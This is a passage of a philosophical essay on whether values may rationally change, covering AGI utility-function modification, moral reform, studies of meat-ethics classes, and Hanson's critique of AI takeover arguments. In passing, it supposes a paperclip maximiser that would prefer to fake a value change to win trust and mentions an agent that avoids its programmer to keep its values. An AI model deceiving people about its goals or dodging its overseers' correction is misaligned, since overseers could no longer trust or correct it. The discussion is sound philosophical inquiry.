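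Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, develop the third exception. They argue that an agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects to do better as measured by its current one. This usually requires that the agent cares how others treat it and that they can see at least part of its utility function. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wants help from Alice. Her help would let it make 10 more paperclips, but she will give it only in return for a reward that would leave it with 2 fewer. Once she has helped, the machine has no reason to reward her, so she refuses. If it visibly rewrites itself to hate breaking promises, she helps and it ends up with 8 more paperclips.

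An agent that wants only paperclips should follow whatever plan produces the most of them, and here the best available plan includes changing what it wants. The machine would prefer to fake the change, but Alice reacts to what it actually wants, and it cannot fool her. Miller and colleagues also imagine a machine that expects enemies. It visibly rewrites itself to loathe green paperclips, and the enemies then make lots of them to hurt it, producing the paperclips it originally wanted.

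They suggest that a machine might similarly rewrite itself to ignore Pascal's muggers. The change would serve the machine's present values because of how other agents would respond, just as taking the pill would serve the woman's if it saved enough lives. Both cases are therefore compatible with the saying that the utility function is not up for grabs. A person who puts a ceiling on her utility because she dislikes paying the mugger has no such justification, unless muggers can see the ceiling and so leave her alone.

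Changes to an agent's values can add up to a disaster even when each one is justified. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each agrees to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their new values, the extra thumbtacks are worth more than all the paperclips they would lose, so they agree. The paperclip maximiser now hates the only thing it originally wanted. It could have avoided this by refusing any later change that was bad by its original utility function. But the more it protects its original goal, the less reason its allies have to trust its commitment to the shared one.

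### Whether people can follow the rule

People rarely assign a numerical probability to a value being correct, and philosophers dispute whether a desire can be treated as a belief about what is good. David Lewis argued that treating desires this way is inconsistent with standard decision theory. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) replies that his argument relied on a condition inconsistent with the theory he used. A person can still apply a rough version of Armstrong's rule by asking whether she can already predict which way a conversation will change her mind.

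Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30% chance that, on reflection, she would value only pleasure. A gifted speaker has offered to convince her that she would. She thinks he would succeed 90% of the time if the claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false. She should then be about 56% confident if he succeeds and about 6% confident if he fails. Weighted by the probability of each result, these average 30%, as the rule requires. But she knows that when a speaker like this convinces her, she comes away 95% sure. Her expected confidence after the talk is therefore about 49%, although she has no reason to raise her confidence above 30% today.

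She can use the rule to recognize that something is wrong, but not to decide what to do about it. She could stay at home, but the Cake or Death agent does the same when it avoids its programmer. The agent avoids the programmer because its design treats the programmer's answer as decisive, whereas she thinks the speaker would convince her of too much. People can easily mistake the first motive for the second. It helps to reverse the case, as in the informal tests for a convenient change of values. If she would happily listen to an equally gifted speaker who defended friendship, she probably doesn't object to the speaker's skill.

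The rule also applies only to some kinds of foreseen change. Arntzenius (2008) defends a related principle about desires in *No Regrets* and notes that it permits changes of taste. A man may prefer bananas today and know that he will prefer oranges tomorrow. He violates the principle only if he now wants a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning he will want an orange for that same lunch. *Desire Reflection*, a blog post about the paper, adds that such principles are plausible only when the later desire comes from evidence rather than something like a knock on the head. People often disagree about which of these a change in terminal values resembles. A new father who stops caring about his career may say that holding his daughter taught him what matters, while his colleagues may attribute the change to lack of sleep.

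Foreseeing regret does not always mean that a choice is a mistake, either. In an example from the same post, Mary can buy a $1 ticket that gives her a 50% chance of winning $1,000. Without a ticket, she has only a tiny chance of winning, through an administrative error. Later, she forgets whether she bought one and learns whether she won. Whether or not she won, she will hope that she did not buy the ticket, since she would have the same prize and an extra dollar. She can foresee this, but she should still buy the ticket. The philosopher Dana Howard, who writes about medical decisions, thinks that expecting regret can be a good reason to pause even when it does not reveal a mistake, because it makes a patient face the fact that her choice may change her priorities.

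Armstrong's designers decide what makes a utility function correct. The largest obstacle is that nobody has done this for people. The graduate torn between medicine and music may know that she will come to love whichever she studies. By Armstrong's standard, she is rigging the result, since her action determines which value she expects to hold. But if no fact about her already favours medicine or music, there is no correct answer for her to avoid. Conservation of expected ethics gives her a reason not to dodge evidence about what she values, but no way to choose once that evidence has run out.

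## What the two claims imply for moral reform

Moral reform is a deliberate change in what a person or society treats as right, wrong or worth protecting. Someone who accepts both claims can still support many reformers, who argue that people have the facts wrong or are failing to live by values they already hold. The claims raise a difficulty for a reformer who asks people to give up some of their values in favor of a principle. If human values are complex, her principle probably leaves out things that people care about, and if the utility function is not up for grabs, she cannot tell them that rationality requires them to stop caring about those things.

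### Four kinds of reform

Consider a village whose people drown women they take for witches. A reformer might ask the villagers for any of four changes:

| Kind of reform | In the village | Can rationality support it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Correcting facts** | The villagers think that witches spoil the harvest | Yes |
| **Removing an inconsistency** | They demand proof before punishing a thief, but drown women on a rumour | Yes, though they could drop the demand for proof instead |
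| **Extending a value to new beings** | They protect neighbours from false charges, but not travellers | Only if their reason for protecting neighbours also applies to travellers |
| **Replacing a terminal value** | They enjoy the drownings for their own sake | Not unless their other values favour the change |

Correcting the villagers' factual beliefs does not change their terminal values. They still want a good harvest, but they no longer think that drowning anyone will produce one. Removing an inconsistency falls under one of the saying's two exceptions. The result may disappoint the reformer, though, because the villagers could also become consistent by hanging thieves on a rumour.

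Extending a value is harder to classify. If the villagers protect their neighbours because a false charge can destroy an innocent person, they overlooked a reason they already had to protect travellers, and the exception for error covers this. If they care about their neighbours only because they are neighbours, the reformer is asking them to acquire a new value. We can sometimes tell which by changing one feature of the case at a time. Alfred would stop caring about his puppy's happiness if he knew it was a robot, so its ability to feel is part of what he cares about. If he also minds when a stranger's dog is in pain, ownership cannot be the only thing that matters to him.

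The complexity of value makes this kind of test less reliable. "Suffering is bad" is a shorter rule than "suffering is bad, but much worse in people and dogs than in pigs," so a reformer may assume that everyone really holds the shorter one. But if human values are complex, some of the exceptions may be part of what a person values, and the reformer needs evidence that a particular exception is a mistake. For example, the person may defend the exception by saying that pigs hardly feel pain, and the reformer can check whether that is true.

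A villager who enjoys drownings for their own sake may still have a reason to change if he wishes he were kinder, as Harriet does. If he has no such wish, argument may never persuade him. His neighbours can still pass a law against drowning people, because they value the victims' lives and do not need his agreement. According to *complexity of value*, moral claims can be about a definite subject even if some possible minds would not care about it. So the neighbours can consistently say that he acts wrongly and that he has made no error in reasoning.

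### The abolition of slavery

British and American abolitionists mostly relied on the first three kinds of argument. In the 1780s, supporters of the slave trade said that it trained sailors for the navy. Thomas Clarkson, who gathered evidence for the British campaign, used crew lists to show that the trade killed many of them. The campaigners also printed a plan of the slave ship *Brookes* with 482 people lying side by side, which showed readers how little room the captives had.

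Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, argued in an 1852 speech in Rochester, New York, that Americans were inconsistent to celebrate a declaration that all men are created equal while holding millions of people as property. He said he did not need to prove that a slave was a human being, because slaveholders had conceded it in their own laws, which treated slaves as responsible for what they did. In Virginia, he said, 72 crimes carried the death penalty for a black man, and only two of them did for a white man.

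The British campaign argued for extension with its emblem, which showed a kneeling man in chains and the question "Am I not a man and a brother?" Anyone who already believed that men should treat one another as brothers had to explain why that belief did not apply to the man in chains.

However, slaveholders could become consistent without freeing anyone. In 1861, Alexander Stephens, the vice-president of the Confederacy, said that Thomas Jefferson's generation had been wrong to assume that the races were equal, and that the new government rested on the opposite idea. This removed the contradiction Douglass had described. Stephens relied on a false claim about black people, so a reformer could still appeal to the facts. A slaveholder who made no such claim and simply valued being a master would have been harder to answer. An abolitionist would have had to find some other value of his that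 counted against slavery, or defeat him politically.

A slave society also had no single set of values for reformers to change. Enslaved people already wanted to be free. In Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, they won their freedom by revolt. Britain paid slaveholders £20 million when it abolished slavery in most of its empire, and the United States abolished slavery after a civil war. So the abolitionists' case is compatible with both claims, but its success is weak evidence of what argument alone can achieve.

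### Animals and the expanding circle

In 1789, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that the important question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. His readers already thought suffering was bad in people, so he was asking them to extend that value to animals. James Rachels's article "The Basic Argument for Vegetarianism" (2004) adds facts about modern farms and argues that people's enjoyment of the taste of meat does not justify the amount of suffering that producing it involves. Someone who thinks it is wrong to torment a cat for fun can accept this argument without acquiring a new terminal value.

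It is less clear how much weight animals should then have. Suppose a man would let any number of chickens die to save his grandmother. If he gives her life a value of 1,000,000 and each chicken a value of 1, and adds the values, he should let her die to save 1,000,001 chickens. Giving chickens no value is the simplest way to avoid this, but it misdescribes his values if he would be angry to see someone torture a chicken. He could say instead that the value of all chickens together never reaches 1,000,000, or that chickens matter only when no person's life is at stake. Under either rule, he would still save his grandmother and have a reason to object to factory farms.

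Peter Singer gave a general explanation of moral progress in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He took the image from the historian W. E. H. Lecky, who had described people's concern as widening from the family to the nation, then to humanity and finally to animals. Singer's argument is roughly this:

1. Natural selection made people care about relatives, about those who return favours and, to some extent, about their own group.
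2. It also gave them the ability to reason, which is useful for many other purposes.
3. People who live together have to justify their actions to one another. "It benefits me" will not persuade anyone else, so they look for reasons that the whole group could accept.
4. Once they accept that their own interests do not count for more just because they are theirs, they have no good reason to stop at the edge of the group or the species.

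Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who step onto it may end up further along than they intended.

The last step is the weakest. A whole group could accept "everyone should put their own family first" as a reason, since it gives every family the same permission. So people can justify themselves to others without concluding that all interests count equally. Singer can reply that "my species first" sounds a lot like "my race first," and ask why only one is acceptable. This is a strong challenge to anyone who objects to racism because it ignores its victims' interests, but the challenge relies on what that person already values.

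Singer is a utilitarian who wants people to widen their circle of moral concern and also to give equal interests equal weight, whoever has them. He allows that parents should usually take special care of their own children, because this tends to have good results. But most mothers value a daughter's welfare for its own sake, and more than a stranger's. A mother could include pigs in her circle and keep that terminal value, but she would have to replace it to see her extra concern for her daughter as only a useful habit.

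### Greene's argument and Berker's objection

Reformers who want a simpler morality have to deal with intuitions that conflict with it. Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene have argued that people should distrust some of these. They target intuitions that favour deontology, which emphasises rights and duties, over consequentialism, which judges acts only by their results.

Most people think it is acceptable to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one. Most also think it is wrong to save the five by pushing a large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, Greene explains the difference by evolution. Our ancestors could hurt one another at close range long before anyone could reason abstractly, so the thought of pushing someone sets off an emotional alarm. The thought of diverting the trolley with a switch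 does not, which leaves people free to compare the number of deaths.

Greene thinks philosophers who defend a rule against pushing are largely inventing reasons for a reaction they already had. He describes an experiment in which people chose between identical pairs of tights and explained their choice by the knit or the sheerness, much like the men who praised the smile of a woman they had not picked.

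Greene and his colleagues tested the trolley reaction in a 2009 study. When someone pushed the man off the footbridge by hand, 31% of participants approved. When he used a pole, so that he never touched the man, 33% approved. When he used a switch to drop the man through a trapdoor, 59% approved if he was standing nearby and 63% if he was far away. The man's death stops the trolley in every version. People's judgments therefore seem to depend heavily on whether the killer uses the force of his own muscles, and much less on whether he is close to his victim.

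Selim Berker argues in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that findings of this kind do not support the conclusions Greene and Singer draw from them. If they reject an intuition because it is emotional or because it evolved, their inference is bad, since such an intuition may still be right. If they reject it because it responds to something morally irrelevant, such as muscular force, their argument rests entirely on a moral intuition about what is relevant, and the brain scans add nothing to it.

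The first half of Berker's objection is especially strong for anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's account of where values come from. According to that account, evolution produced people's concern for the five as well as their horror at pushing the one, so a person who gave up every value that evolution produced would have none left.

The second half is less damaging to Greene. Suppose a study found that judges give longer sentences to black defendants than to white ones for the same crime. We need a moral belief to conclude that the sentences are unfair, but we also need the study, because the judges may not know that race affects their decisions. Similarly, someone who learns that her moral judgment depends on muscular force may decide that she never meant to care about that, which would be a correction under the exception for error. But another person may learn the same thing and still think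 it especially terrible to kill a man with one's own hands, and the experiment does not show that he is mistaken.

Heinzelmann (2018), in *Deontology Defended*, takes Greene's central claim to be that deontological judgements come from certain emotions and not from reason. If Hume was right that ends come from passions, this is no special objection to deontology, since concern for the greater number also depends on a passion. Greene is sympathetic to Hume and suspects that every moral judgement has some emotional component. He thinks the emotion behind consequentialist judgements works like a currency, which people can weigh and exchange, while the emotion behind deontological judgements works like an alarm. That may be a good description, but people can value things in both ways, and a father who will not consider selling his child at any price is not failing to calculate.

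In *Cognitive (neuro)science and bioethics*, Blumenthal-Barby describes a later version of the argument, in which Greene compares moral thinking to a camera. Automatic settings are quick and usually good enough, but an unusual picture may need manual control. Similarly, people's quick reactions may be a poor guide to problems their ancestors never faced, so they should think these through deliberately. This is sensible advice about means, but people who deliberate still have to know what they value, and they cannot calculate whether only well-being should count.

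*Complexity of value* notes that the complexity of human values counts against a simple ethics only if all of those values are morally relevant. Greene could therefore instead accept Frankena's long list as a description of what people want, and say that morality is the part they use to settle disputes between groups with different customs. Well-being might be the only thing on the list that every group cares about enough for that purpose. Unlike value monism, this position allows that people want freedom or beauty for its own sake. But Greene would have to explain why a promise or a right is not morally relevant, and Berker could again ask whether science had any part in the explanation. Even if Greene succeeded, people would still have to decide how much weight to give morality against everything else they want.

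### Whether argument changes what people do

If people mostly invent reasons for reactions they already have, moral arguments may not change their conduct. Philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is morally bad, but they report eating it at about the same rate. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, used purchase records to test whether a class on the ethics of eating meat changed what students bought. Cokelet and Singer expected the students to buy less meat afterward, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

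The researchers studied 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. Some discussion groups read Rachels's article, and the rest read an article by Singer about giving to charity. Each group spent 50 minutes discussing its article, and students could also watch a related video. The researchers obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. They focused mainly on purchases of at least $4.99, which excludes most snacks and drinks.

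They repeated the experiment in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023). This time, all 730 students in the study read Rachels, about half also watched a film with footage from factory farms, and the comparison group came from outside the courses. These are the shares of larger purchases that contained meat:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **First study: charity class** | 52% | 52% |
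| **First study: meat class** | 52% | 45% |
| **Second study: no class** | 52% | 53% |
| **Second study: meat class without film** | 50% | 47% |
| **Second study: meat class with film** | 51% | 37% |

In the first study, the students who read Rachels cut their meat purchases by about an eighth. Almost none of them became vegetarians. The researchers went through the records of the students who bought the least meat and found only one who seemed to have stopped buying it after the class.

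The second study had receipts for only 113 of the students who took the class, which gave it about a 51% chance of detecting an effect as large as the first study's. The fall among students who did not see the film could easily be chance if we count only larger purchases. If we count all purchases, it went from 30% to 25%, which barely passed the usual statistical test. The second study settled one doubt about the first, in which vegetarians had taught all the classes on meat. Most of the teachers in the second study ate meat, and their students cut back about as much as the vegetarians' students did.

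There are other reasons for caution. The researchers could not assign students to classes entirely at random. In the first study, they gave students vouchers for a campus restaurant with well-advertised vegan dishes. Of the students who used them, 10% chose something vegetarian or vegan, whichever class they had taken. But only a third of the students used their vouchers, so this part of the study could have missed a small effect. Scientific American reports that the psychologist Strohminger was amazed that one day in class could make such a difference, and could not rule out some unknown cause.

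It is also unclear how long such changes last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment at Occidental College in which students heard about the effects of meat on health and the climate. Their meat purchases fell from about 58% of meals to 54%, then slowly returned to nearly their old level by the end of the year. But longer records, covering more than 100,000 meals, show that meat purchases fell by 5.6 percentage points after teaching about meat and the climate, with no sign of reversal after three years. *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, which summarises a review of the most rigorous trials, concludes that no persuasive message is yet a well-validated way to get people to eat fewer animal products. Reinstein, Capitán and Jan (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that two outside evaluators were mostly critical of that review and wanted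 a more systematic approach.

If the effect is real, it may not have come from the argument. In the first study, 43% of the students in the meat classes agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity classes. But students' opinions correlated only weakly with their purchases (−0.13), accounting for less than 2% of the variation. Scientific American reports that Schwitzgebel suspected social influence had mattered most and rational argument least, while his co-authors thought reason might have played a bigger role. In the second study, reading and discussion changed opinions about as much without the film as with it, which is some evidence for the co-authors' view.

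None of this shows that the students' terminal values changed. Some may have learned how farms treat animals, some may have decided to act on a concern they already had, and some may just have lost their appetite for meat. The results from the charity classes suggest caution about more demanding arguments. Singer argues in his article that it is unethical to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save a life. Afterwards, students who had read it were less inclined than those who had read about meat to say they would avoid spending large amounts on luxuries. They may have reacted against the argument, or they may have better understood how much they would have to give up.

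### Change over many generations

Over centuries, people's values also change in ways that no reformer plans. In a 2009 comment, Dai suggested that some human values may not deserve to last. Someone who thinks the utility function is not up for grabs will ask what standard those values fail to meet. If the standard is another human value, Dai's suggestion is compatible with that claim. For example, a man who enjoys revenge can still hope that his grandchildren will not enjoy it.

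One worry is that the two claims make people too conservative. If human values are fragile, so that losing even one could ruin the future, the cautious policy is to keep them all. A council that adopted this policy in 1700 might have protected slavery along with friendship. Defenders can answer that support for slavery was only an apparent value, which reflection would have corrected. Yudkowsky designed coherent extrapolated volition partly to avoid making such mistakes permanent. But the council would have needed to know which of its values were mistakes, and most members would probably have said that slavery was not one of them. People who defend a prejudice today may feel just as certain, and they can make refusing an argument look respectable by saying that the utility function is not up for grabs.

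The opposite worry is complacency. People tend to approve of the changes that produced them, because they judge those changes by the values they ended up with. Our approval of the last three centuries of moral change is therefore weak evidence that we would approve of the next three. If people gradually lost interest in truth or friendship, they would not miss it, and they might describe the loss as progress. Abolition is a better example of progress than most because the people it freed wanted it at the time, so the evidence for it does not depend only on our own values. Someone who expects moral change to go well should be able to point to a similar check on future changes.

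Hanson thinks that the argument for fearing changed values applies too widely. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), he discusses *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares about superhuman AI. In Hanson's summary, they argue that we can infer very little about what a mind will want in new circumstances from the process that shaped it. Nobody could have predicted from natural selection that people would enjoy ice cream or sex with contraception. They conclude that we cannot predict what today's AIs will want once they are far more powerful, and that most of what those AIs might want would lead them to kill us.

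Hanson objects that training and selection will change our descendants too. If we divide all future creatures into a small "us" and a much bigger "them", the same reasoning implies that we cannot predict what they will want and that they will be more powerful than we are, so we should expect them to kill us and should prevent them from ever existing. Since hardly anyone accepts this about human descendants, he concludes that something is wrong with the argument. He doubts that joy is as rare among possible minds as the book suggests, that we can learn nothing about later behaviour from training, and that all influence has to come at the beginning. There might instead be a long period in which people respond to what AIs do and reward some behaviours over others.

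Some people told Hanson that AIs might change faster than human descendants would. He answered that culture also changes people's values quickly, and that he did not see why speed should be measured in years rather than in the number of events the humans or AIs experience. Others said that human desires are harder to reshape, but he thinks culture makes people quite pliable. He is right that the difference is one of degree, but it could still be large, because human children, unlike newly trained AIs, start with much the same brains as their parents and grow up among them.

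A commenter on the post replied that fun and everything else of value could survive if beings who love fun deliberately make others who love it. He compared this to designing a car engine. Most arrangements of iron do not make a good engine, but that does not mean every change to the design will ruin it. An engineer who knows what the engine is for can improve it, but a long series of random changes to the blueprint will certainly break it.

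This is a good answer to the charge that any change destroys value. Accepting it also means accepting much of what Hanson said about human descendants, since it implies that they would lose what we value if nobody guided the changes. The two may therefore disagree mainly about how common unguided drift is and how much harm it does. Suppose a civilisation accidentally loses 2% of its remaining values in each generation. After 100 generations (roughly 2,500 years), it will have about 13% of its original values. If people notice and reverse nine out of ten of these losses, it will have about 82%.

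People have to judge changes in their values by the values they have at the time, whereas an engineer can test an engine by driving the car. Without some way to tell a reform from a loss, the people of 1700 would probably have restored slavery too if they had tried to reverse nine out of ten of the changes they noticed.
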